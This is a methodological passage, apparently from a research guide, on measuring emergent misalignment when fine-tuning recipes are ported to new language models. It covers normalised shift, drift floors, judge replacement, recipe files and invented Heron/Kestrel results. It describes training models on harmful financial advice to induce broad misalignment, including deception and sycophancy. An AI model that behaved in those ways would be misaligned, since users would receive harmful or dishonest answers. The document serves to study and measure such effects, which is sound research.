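Changing the test questions can reverse a comparison even with the same judge. Domingues and colleagues tested all 104 of their harmful fine-tunes on Betley and colleagues' eight questions and on EMERGE's own items. The two sets of results correlated at 0.84 but ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed in normalised shift (explained below) by more than 0.20 on at least one of EMERGE's eight behaviours. Adding or dropping questions for one model would therefore change what its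 score measures.

The answer format also needs to stay the same. Domingues and colleagues cite Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), a study of open models, as evidence that the misaligned rate is highly sensitive to answer format. The coding cue in *Conditional misalignment*, which asked for answers as a Python string, raised GPT-4o's rate from below 0.4% to more than 20% (see section 7). If a recipe includes several formats, every model should answer in all of them, and the report should give a rate for each format.

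Multiple-choice and open-ended tests can also support different conclusions. *Alignment Forecasting* removed suspicious examples from ordinary chat data before training. In multiple-choice tests, all four models gained the least misalignment with this method, or tied for the least. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the method again had the lowest misalignment score, but the uncertainty was too large to show a clear advantage over not filtering the data.

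Whether to include refusals in the total depends on the behaviour being tested. When a prompt asks for a racist insult, refusing is the aligned response, so EMERGE keeps refusals in the total. When a factual question tests for hallucination, a refusal contains no claim to check, so EMERGE leaves it out. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and gives 12 misaligned answers. Its misalignment rate is 12% with refusals included and 20% without them. Researchers should therefore set the rule for each behaviour in advance and apply it to every model.

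### Measuring a rise against the room left for it

A model that already misbehaves 60% of the time can't get worse by 50 percentage points. EMERGE allows for this by dividing the rise in the rate by the largest rise possible:

normalised shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The susceptibility scores in section 4 are averages of this shift. Here are two invented cases:

| | Rate before | Rate after | Rise | Normalised shift |
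|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.28 | 18 points | 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 8 points | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 |

Out of 100 answers, A started with 90 good ones and lost 18, while B started with 40 and lost 8. If training turned no bad answers into good ones, it spoiled a fifth of the good answers in both models. The normalised shift is useful for comparing this fraction between models, and for averaging behaviours that start at very different rates. Without it, a behaviour that was already common would add little to the average, even if training spoiled all the remaining good answers.

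The shared value of 0.20 is misleading as a measure of added harm, because training adds 18 bad answers per 100 requests for model A and only 8 for model B. It also doesn't show which model is safer to use, even though B is much worse than A both before and after training.

The choice of measure changes the order of real models. These are Domingues and colleagues' results for deception, averaged over their thirteen datasets:

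| Model | Rate before | Rise | Normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 23.7 points | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 points | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 17.8 points | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 14.1 points | 0.334 |

Gemma-4-31B has the smallest rise of the four but the second-largest normalised shift. A reader who saw only the last column might think training made Gemma and Llama deceptive to about the same extent, even though Llama's rate rose almost twice as much.

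A high baseline also makes the normalised shift noisier. An error of two percentage points in the rate after training changes the shift by about 0.02 if the baseline is 10%, but by 0.05 if it is 60% and by 0.20 if it is 90%. The shift can never exceed 1, but it can fall as low as −0.11 with a baseline of 10% and −1.5 with a baseline of 60%. When a team averages shifts across behaviours, a drop in one common behaviour can therefore cancel out rises in several rarer ones.

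For these reasons, anyone who ports a recipe should publish every normalised shift with the rates before and after training, which readers can't calculate from the shift alone.

### A floor based on harmless training

Many comparisons need to establish whether the recipe made a model misaligned, as well as by how much. A single cut-off for every model, such as a three-point rise, would be unfair if harmless fine-tuning alone moves one model by four points and another by almost nothing. To account for this drift, *Alignment Forecasting* requires a change to pass two tests, one for statistical significance and one for effect size.

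The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, and each question has one misaligned option. A model answers each question 20 times, and its score on a question is the share of its answers that pick the misaligned option.

**Gate A** asks whether the rise is likely to be chance.

1. For each question, subtract the starting model's score from the fine-tuned model's score. Pairing the scores like this cancels out differences in how difficult the questions are.
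2. Set aside the zeros and rank the other differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
4. Calculate how often a sum at least this high would occur if each sign were a coin flip. The rise passes if this probability is below 0.05.

This is a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one-sided because only an increase in misalignment counts. Suppose five questions change by +0.10, +0.25, −0.05, +0.15 and +0.30. The negative change is the smallest in absolute size, so it has rank 1, and the positive ranks add up to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. Two of the 32 possible sign patterns give a sum of 14 or more, so the probability is 2/32 = 0.0625 and the rise narrowly misses significance. A t-test would suit these data less well because it assumes roughly normal differences, whereas most scores on easy questions are exactly zero.

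With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can pass Gate A. **Gate B** therefore requires the average rise to exceed a floor:

floor = mean + K × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from measuring how much the failure mode changes in each of six harmless fine-tunes of the same model, on factual questions about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. A result counts as misalignment only if it passes both gates.

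Here are invented figures for two models, with K = 2 for both:

| | Shifts after six harmless fine-tunes, in points | Mean | Standard deviation | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 5.8 |

If harmful training raises the rate by three points in both models and both pass Gate A, the answer is yes for model A and no for model B, because B's rise is no larger than its average rise after harmless training. The floor is a component set by rule, so it is calculated the same way for every model but its value differs.

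### Choosing K, and paying for the floor

K has to be high enough that ordinary drift doesn't count as misalignment, but low enough that real effects still do. *Alignment Forecasting* chooses K separately for each model using only its harmless runs. For each of the 20 ways to choose three of the six runs, the benchmark calculates floors from those three and checks how often the other three exceed them. K is the smallest value tried for which this happens at most 5% of the time on average. The benchmark then freezes K so that new datasets can't change old labels.

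This method probably makes the floor stricter than intended. If the shifts were normally distributed, a floor based on three runs would need a K of about 3.4 for a 5% false-alarm rate. A floor based on six runs would need only about 2.2, because six runs give a better estimate of the spread. Using 3.4 with six runs would lower the false-alarm rate to a little over 1%. *Alignment Forecasting* estimates its false-alarm rate at 0.76%, which is also well below 5%. This caution makes sense for a benchmark, but the floor will miss some small real effects.

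Six runs are still few enough that one can noticeably move the floor. Recalculating the benchmark's floors without the health dataset changed 8 of its 426 test labels, all from no to yes.

A very stable model has the opposite problem, because its floor can be close to zero. Among the benchmark's positive labels on non-benign data, 15% involved a rise of less than one point. Requiring a rise of at least two points would have cut the test set's positive labels from 95 to 81. Someone porting a recipe could set such a minimum for all models in advance, if smaller effects wouldn't matter in practice.

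The main extra work is six more training runs per model, or 30 for a port to five models. Testing each run also takes 64,000 answers (16 failure modes, 200 questions per mode and 20 answers per question), though each answer is only a choice between options. *Alignment Forecasting* doesn't give forecasters the floors, because it aims to predict misalignment without doing training runs.

The choice of harmless data also matters. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets that were odd but not malicious. After training, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned with the dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% with the dataset of crude toilet-related answers. These are rates after training rather than increases from the original model, but they suggest that strange data can cause more drift than factual questions do. A floor from ordinary questions and answers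 may therefore be too low for a recipe with unusual training data. To address this, the team could replace some of the six runs with extra seeds of the matched control, which has the recipe's own prompts (see section 3). Using only control seeds would leave out the variation between harmless datasets.

A report should give the rise and the floor alongside the yes-or-no label. In the invented example, harmless training makes B about three points worse on average. That is a good reason not to blame the harmful data for a change of the same size, but the change is still a problem for anyone who uses B after fine-tuning it.

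### When identical rules treat models differently

Discarding incoherent answers can remove many more answers from one model than from another. Suppose models A and B each give 100 answers. A gives 60 coherent answers, of which 12 are misaligned, and B gives 95, of which 19 are misaligned, so both rates are 20%. If all the discarded answers were misaligned, the rates would be 52% for A and 24% for B. If none were, they would be 12% and 19%. The 20% figure is therefore much less certain for A. Researchers running a recipe on a new model should report the number of discarded answers and the misalignment rate under both assumptions.

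Domingues and colleagues checked part of this problem by recalculating their results using only items scored both before and after training. The new shifts had a correlation of 1.00 with the originals, so a change in the mix of items doesn't explain the results. The check can't show how a model would have answered if training hadn't made it incoherent.

Lost capability can also look like misalignment. A model that has forgotten a fact may state something false, and a judge with the correct answer will score this as hallucination. In EMERGE, larger capability losses were weakly correlated with more hallucination (0.27) and almost uncorrelated with sycophancy or discrimination, so lost capability probably explains little of the overall pattern, though it could still explain much of one model's score. To check, the team can ask about the same facts in neutral multiple-choice questions. If the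 fine-tuned model picks the right options but gives false answers in conversation, forgetting isn't the cause.

A judge may favour models from its own family. One of EMERGE's judges is Llama-3.1-70B, and one of the tested models is Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama judge gave that model a susceptibility of 0.299, which is 0.014 lower than the 0.313 from GPT-4.1-mini. The Llama judge's scores were lower by more for two models from other families, Ministral-3-14B (by 0.028) and Gemma-3-12B (by 0.024), so Llama-3.3-70B got no unusual advantage. Anyone who ports a recipe and uses two judges from different families can make this comparison without generating new answers.

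Providers may block some answers. In the training part of *Alignment Forecasting*, only 44 of 154 model-dataset pairs have results for all sixteen failure modes. The others lack one or two, which the paper attributes to provider moderation. A blocked answer should count as missing data rather than a refusal, because the model itself may have been willing to answer. If the filter screens answers, it probably removes the worst ones, and the failure rate among the rest will be too low. Averages should cover only the items available for every model, with the number of blocked answers listed separately.

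### Replacing a retired judge

Companies eventually retire the judge models they host, and a newer model may not support the same scoring method. Domingues and colleagues needed judges that returned the probabilities of many possible scores. The base GPT-5 models didn't return these probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra rejected the request. GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5 versions returned at most five, compared with twenty from the previous generation. A team that replaces GPT-4o with one of these models may also have to change how it calculates scores.

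The solution is to keep every answer from every port, including those from starting models and controls. When a judge is about to retire, the team scores the stored answers from earlier models with both the old judge and its replacement. If the old scores are on file, only the new judge has to run. In this invented example, model C arrives after the change:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
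| Model A | 20% | 14% |
| Model B | 12% | 13% |
| Model C | – | 15% |

C is the most misaligned of the three models under the new judge, but it looks safer than A when compared with A's old rate of 20%. A conversion factor wouldn't solve this, because the judge change affected A and B differently. A's rate fell by 30%, but applying the same reduction to B would give 8.4% instead of 13%. The comparison should use the new judge's scores for all three models. The old scores are still useful for showing how much of any change from earlier reports is due to the judge.

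Baselines need re-scoring too, because the rate before training appears twice in the normalised shift. The floor for Gate B also has to be recalculated if a judge scored the harmless runs. *Alignment Forecasting* avoids this because its multiple-choice questions need no judge.

The old and new judges can agree closely and both be wrong. EMERGE's two judges agree with each other at 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with a human annotator is only about 0.60, though the human-labelled set deliberately contains more hard cases. For deception, which had the largest average normalised shift in EMERGE, agreement with the annotator is 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The team should therefore keep a set of human-labelled answers, preferably labelled by more than one person, and test each new judge on it. It also helps if one of the two judges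 is an open-weight model, because the team can store its weights and keep running it when the other judge is no longer available.

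## A complete port, from the recipe file to the reported result

Before the first training run, the team should put every choice into one recipe file that its training and testing scripts read directly. If people write out the same settings in two places, the copies can end up with different values. Africa and Mani list two different sets of values for emergent misalignment (see section 5). They also list two for reward hacking, where one gives the smaller models 5 epochs and the other gives them 3. Anyone porting that recipe has to check the code to find out which is right.

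Scripts can also check the file before training. The EMERGE software from Domingues and colleagues checks each dataset's format as it loads and rejects malformed datasets before the experiment starts.

### The recipe table

Suppose a recipe trains models on incorrect financial advice. Its designers developed it on an open model called Heron, and another team is porting it to a new open model, Kestrel. Both models and all their results are invented. The maintainer in the last column is whoever publishes the recipe file.

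| Part | Status | Value or rule | Budget per model | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | by rule | newest dense, instruction-tuned release in its family, exact version saved | one model | maintainer |
| Training and control examples | fixed | 5,400 finance questions, each with a harmful and a harmless answer, in a saved order | none | maintainer |
| Held-out finance questions | fixed | 200 for choosing the learning rate, 400 for measuring narrow-task learning | none | maintainer |
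| Loss | fixed | answer and end-of-turn tokens only | none | maintainer |
| Optimizer and schedule | fixed | AdamW, no weight decay, gradient clipping at 1.0, 3% warm-up, then linear decay | none | maintainer |
| Epochs and batch size | fixed | one epoch, 32 examples per update | none | maintainer |
| LoRA rank and scaling | fixed | rank 32, α = 64, s = α/r = 2 | none | maintainer |
| Adapter placement | by rule | every part that mixes information between tokens, and every MLP | none | maintainer |
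| Learning rate | by rule | 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the shared run, then the lowest rate that ties for the best loss on harmless answers | 5 runs | maintainer |
| Chat template | by rule | the developer's own, for that exact version | none | maintainer |
| System prompt | fixed | "You are a helpful assistant." | none | maintainer |
| Reasoning mode | by rule | off, then the developer's default | 2 rounds of tests | maintainer |
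| Test scenarios and answers per prompt | fixed | plain, paraphrased and cued versions, 10 answers each | none | maintainer |
| Prompt search | adjustable | wording, layout and tool instructions only | 30 attempts and 8 hours per search | port team |
| Judges, rubric and thresholds | fixed | two judges, exact versions saved | none | maintainer |
| Drift floor | by rule | mean + K × standard deviation over six harmless fine-tunes | 6 runs, optional | maintainer |

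The optimizer and schedule settings are the ones Domingues and colleagues used. The shared learning rate is the one the table's rule gave for Heron, so Heron's shared and re-tuned results are the same. If the designers had chosen that rate another way, Heron would need its own sweep and six more runs to make the re-tuned comparison fair.

The port team can choose freely in only one row. It can propose other changes to the maintainer, but those changes belong in a new version of the recipe.

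The team should publish a dated copy of the recipe file before the first run, along with the target for narrow-task learning and the rules for interpreting a null result. Readers can then see whether the team changed a rule after seeing the results. Africa and Mani measure emergent misalignment with the original eight questions and 48 pre-registered ones, and calculate a separate rate for each set. Pre-registering a port would extend this practice from test questions to the whole recipe.

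### The 23 fine-tunes

| Step | Data | Fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Heron again, at its original settings | harmful and control, three seeds each | 6 |
| Kestrel at the shared settings | harmful and control, three seeds each | 6 |
| Kestrel at five learning rates | control only, one seed | 5 |
| Kestrel at the chosen rate | harmful and control, three seeds each | 6 |
| Total | | 23 |
| Optional drift floor for Kestrel | six harmless datasets | 6 more, for 29 |

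The team runs the recipe on Heron first because it already knows Heron's result. If the recipe no longer misaligns Heron, the team could not conclude anything from a low score for Kestrel.

In the sweep, Kestrel's loss on the harmless answers to the 200 held-out questions is 1.24 at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 1.17 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, 1.12 at 10⁻⁴, 1.09 at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.10 at 4 × 10⁻⁴. The three control runs at the shared settings ended within 0.01 of one another, so the team treats differences of up to 0.01 as ties. Only the two highest rates tie for the best loss, and under the rule the team picks the lower one, 2 × 10⁻⁴. The file should say in advance that if the best loss is at either end of the range, the team will try one more rate in that direction.

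This rate may still be too low for the harmful data (see section 5), so the file needs a fallback. One option is to double the rate up to twice, with one run on the harmful data after each doubling, and stop once the model reaches the target. The controls then have to run again at the final rate.

Prompt searches and tests in other reasoning modes need no further fine-tunes, because they reuse the same weights.

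### Checks before anyone reads the misalignment scores

The team should run these checks on every model before it calculates any misaligned rates. Otherwise it will probably look harder for faults when a result surprises it.

1. **The rendered text is correct.** Before training, someone decodes ten examples per model and reads both the full text and the part that counts towards the loss. The answer should be complete, and there should be no system prompt that isn't in the file.
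2. **The adapter is active.** An adapter leaves the model's outputs unchanged if it never trained or if the testing software failed to load it. The team compares next-word probabilities on 50 fixed prompts with the adapter on and off. They should differ, and switching the adapter off should restore the starting model's values. The team also lists the trainable parameters in each type of layer, which would reveal a gap in adapter placement.
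3. **The model has learned the narrow task.** Here the target is harmful advice in at least 90% of answers to the 400 held-out finance questions, with reasoning off.
4. **The control is clean.** It should give harmful financial advice about as rarely as the starting model does. A high rate suggests that someone mixed up the two sets of answers.
5. **The model has kept its capabilities.** A fall of more than five percentage points is a warning, as is a large fall in coherent answers.

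The fifth check needs enough questions to detect a five-point fall. Domingues and colleagues use 500 science questions, 200 maths problems and 200 instruction-following tasks, and average the three changes. If a model scores 80% on each, its average has a sampling error of

√((0.16/500 + 0.16/200 + 0.16/200) / 9) = 0.015,

or 1.5 points. The difference between two such averages has an error of about 2 points, and probably less when both models answer the same questions. A five-point fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a three-point fall could be. If the training data overlaps with one of the tests, as maths data does with the maths problems, Domingues and colleagues leave that test out when they compare subjects.

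They also check that the judge's output is readable. If a judge puts less than 25% of its probability on valid scores and refusals combined, they exclude the answer and report it separately. A high share of excluded answers from one model would be a reason to read some of them by hand.

### Results, and the conclusion they permit

The misaligned rates in this invented table are averages over three seeds, with each seed's rate in brackets. Both starting models gave misaligned answers 1% of the time.

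| | Finance task learned | Misaligned, harmful data | Misaligned, control | Coherent answers | Capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, original runs | 94% | 23% (21, 23, 25) | 2% (1, 2, 3) | 97% | −1 point |
| Heron, new runs | 94% | 22% (20, 23, 23) | 2% (1, 2, 3) | 97% | −1 point |
| Kestrel, shared settings | 38% | 3% (2, 3, 4) | 1% (1, 1, 1) | 99% | 0 points |
| Kestrel, re-tuned | 92% | 12% (9, 12, 15) | 2% (1, 2, 3) | 96% | −2 points |

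At the shared settings, Kestrel failed the third check, so its 3% isn't evidence of resistance.

After re-tuning, Kestrel learned the task almost as well as Heron. The gap between harmful and control runs is 10 points for Kestrel and 20 for Heron, so the models differ by 10 points. To see how much of this could be chance, the team calculates the variance across seeds in each of the four groups of runs. The variances are 3 and 1 for Heron's new runs and 9 and 1 for Kestrel's, which gives a standard error of

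√((3 + 1 + 9 + 1) / 3) = 2.2 points.

With so few seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.7 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2, so the difference is probably between 4 and 16 points. With one seed per group, the team couldn't have calculated this interval.

The team could write: "After training on incorrect financial advice, Kestrel gave bad advice on new finance questions about as often as Heron, but was misaligned on other subjects about half as often. At Heron's learning rate, Kestrel learned less than half of the task."

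The results don't show that Kestrel is less susceptible to other datasets or safer against an attacker who searches for the worst settings. It would take 12 more fine-tunes to check the tuning rule as section 5 suggests, by repeating the final runs at three times each model's chosen rate.

### If the older model's result has changed

Heron's new average is one point below the original, well within the variation between seeds. But this comparison can only detect a change of about four points or more, so a small change in the software could go unnoticed.

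If Heron had fallen from 23% to 12%, the team could find the cause without more training, provided it had saved Heron's original answers and adapters:

1. Score the original answers again with the current judge. If the rate falls to about 12%, the judge has changed.
2. If it stays near 23%, generate new answers from the original adapters. A fall at this point means that the software for generating answers has changed.
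3. If the rate is still near 23%, the change is in training.

Domingues and colleagues seed each batch of generated answers separately, so a run repeats exactly if the seed, batch size and generation software are the same. The recipe file should therefore record the batch size for testing as well as for training.

### What to cut when time or compute is short

The team can drop two of the 23 runs without losing anything important. One is the sweep run at the shared learning rate, because the team has already trained three controls at that rate on the same data. The other is one of the final controls, because the sweep run at the winning rate can replace it if it has the right seed. If the shared rate wins the sweep, the final six runs are unnecessary too.

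The team should cut the optional drift floor next. It matters most when the effect is small, and a gap of 20 points over the matched control is convincing without it. Then the team can use one seed instead of three for both Heron and Kestrel's shared settings, which saves eight runs. Heron's check will then detect only a large change, such as the effect disappearing. The sweep can shrink to three rates, each four times the one before.

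The final comparison needs at least two seeds each for the harmful and control runs, which brings the minimum to 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 fine-tunes, or nine if the two overlapping runs are counted only once. The original runs can serve as Heron's side of the comparison if the single new pair agrees with them. It also helps to train one harmful and one control model first and run the checks on them, because a template error found then wastes two runs instead of six.

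A port should always include the matched control, the test of whether the model learned the narrow task, and the tests of the starting model. Domingues and colleagues put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to their fine-tuned models but not to the starting models, so they can't calculate how much training changed the rates on those questions.

### What a closed fine-tuning service rules out

If Kestrel were available only through its developer's fine-tuning service, several steps would be impossible. *Alignment Forecasting* trained both open models and models available only through such a service. Its published settings for the open models are rank 16 (64 for DeepSeek-V3.1), a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32. For OpenAI's models, it set the number of epochs to three and left the other settings to the service. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come partly from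 the service's settings.

A team can't do a shared-settings comparison between an open model and a closed one if the closed model's service hides its settings. It can only report what the service's default produced and give the date, because the provider may change that default later. If the service returns only the finished model, the team can't examine checkpoints either. The team usually can't read the rendered text, choose where the adapters go or switch them off, so the first two checks have to rely on behaviour. If the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice on the held-out finance questions and the starting model doesn't, the training must have had some effect.

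The team can still match learning by varying whatever settings the service exposes, such as the number of epochs or a learning-rate multiplier, until the model reaches the target. Because the team can't save the weights, it should also collect more answers than it needs, including answers to cued questions. If the provider withdraws the model, a later team will be able to score only those answers.

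### What a null result means

A result is null if the harmful runs aren't clearly more misaligned than their controls. The team reads this table from the top and stops at the first row that applies.

| What the team finds | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The older model no longer shows its known effect | no verdict, because the setup is faulty | find what changed |
| The new model hasn't learned the narrow task | failed port | check adapter placement, then raise the learning rate |
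| It has learned the task, but many answers are incoherent or capability has fallen by more than five points | no verdict | retrain at a lower rate |
| Harmful and control runs are both clearly more misaligned than the starting model | benign drift, with no visible effect of the harmful answers | train on other harmless data to measure the drift |
| Seeds disagree, with a clear effect in some and none in others | unresolved | add at least two seeds |
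| It has learned the task and stays coherent, with little misalignment elsewhere | evidence of resistance under these settings | try cued questions, the default reasoning mode and a second dataset |

Qwen3.8-27B's score in EMERGE belongs in the second row, because the model showed no sign of having learned the behaviours it was trained on.

The phrase "under these settings" in the last row is an important limit on the conclusion. The team should also report how large an effect is still consistent with the data. Suppose a re-tuned model has learned the task, and its misaligned rates are 2, 3 and 4% after harmful training and 1, 2 and 3% in the controls. The gap is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 3 points. The team can rule out an effect as large as Heron's 20 points, but not one of 2 points.

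Failed ports should stay in the report. Africa and Mani originally planned to include a fifth model organism based on subliminal learning, the effect behind the owl preference in section 3. They trained five models with five seeds each, but fewer than 20% of the 25 runs (at most four) raised the preference by more than 5% above the baseline. The failure rate varied between architectures. They dropped the organism because they had too few successful runs to study what happened next. In a port, those failures would themselves be a result. If a recipe works on one architecture and fails on another, either it doesn't suit the second or there is a real difference between the two. Other teams can't investigate the failure unless it is reported.

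### Versions of a recipe

Readers can use a version number to see which results they can compare. A number such as 2.1 is enough. The maintainer changes the first digit when new results are no longer comparable with old ones, and the second when adding something that doesn't affect old results.

| Change | Version after 2.1 | What older models need |
|---|---|---|
| New model's name added to the list for document templates | 2.2 | nothing |
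| Extra test scenarios, reported separately | 2.2 | answers to the new scenarios from saved adapters |
| Existing scenario reworded | 3.0 | new answers from saved adapters |
| Judge replaced | 3.0 | new scores for saved answers |
| Threshold changed | 3.0 | new rates from saved scores |
| Learning-rate rule changed | 3.0 | a new sweep and new re-tuned runs; shared-settings results still stand |
| Training examples, loss or shared settings changed | 3.0 | retraining, with controls |
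| Training software updated | still 2.1 | six runs on one older model, and retraining of all models if its result moves |

Replacing the financial advice with medical advice would create a different recipe, which would need its own name. Most of the other changes take little work if the maintainer has saved the adapters, answers and scores. Starting models, controls and harmful models all need the same update.

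*Alignment Forecasting* runs its significance test separately for each combination of model, dataset and failure mode, so that old results stay the same as the benchmark grows. If it had pooled the results of all models, adding a new one could have changed an old "no" to a "yes".

Averages are harder to keep stable. Researchers can add a ninth behaviour to EMERGE without changing its code, but this would change every model's overall score. A model that averages 0.20 over eight behaviours and scores 0.65 on the ninth would rise to 0.25, even though the model had not changed. The maintainer should keep publishing the eight-behaviour average under its old name and give the new one a different name.

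### Reporting shared and re-tuned results side by side

Each result needs a label with the recipe, version and type of comparison, such as "financial advice 2.1, shared settings" or "financial advice 2.1, re-tuned". Each model's two results should appear side by side, with narrow-task learning given next to each misaligned rate. Kestrel's entry would read "3% misaligned, 38% learned" for shared settings and "12% misaligned, 92% learned" for re-tuned, so readers would see that the first rate is low because Kestrel learned less of the narrow task.

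Rankings should compare models only within one type of result. Averaging Kestrel's two rates would give 7.5%, which describes neither the published script nor a model that has learned the task. Ranking each model by its higher rate would unfairly favor models with both types of result, because they get two chances at a high score.

The team should say in advance which result is the main one, based on the purpose of the comparison (see section 2). In the re-tuned results, a model that misses the target for narrow-task learning stays in the table, marked "task not learned", but is not ranked.
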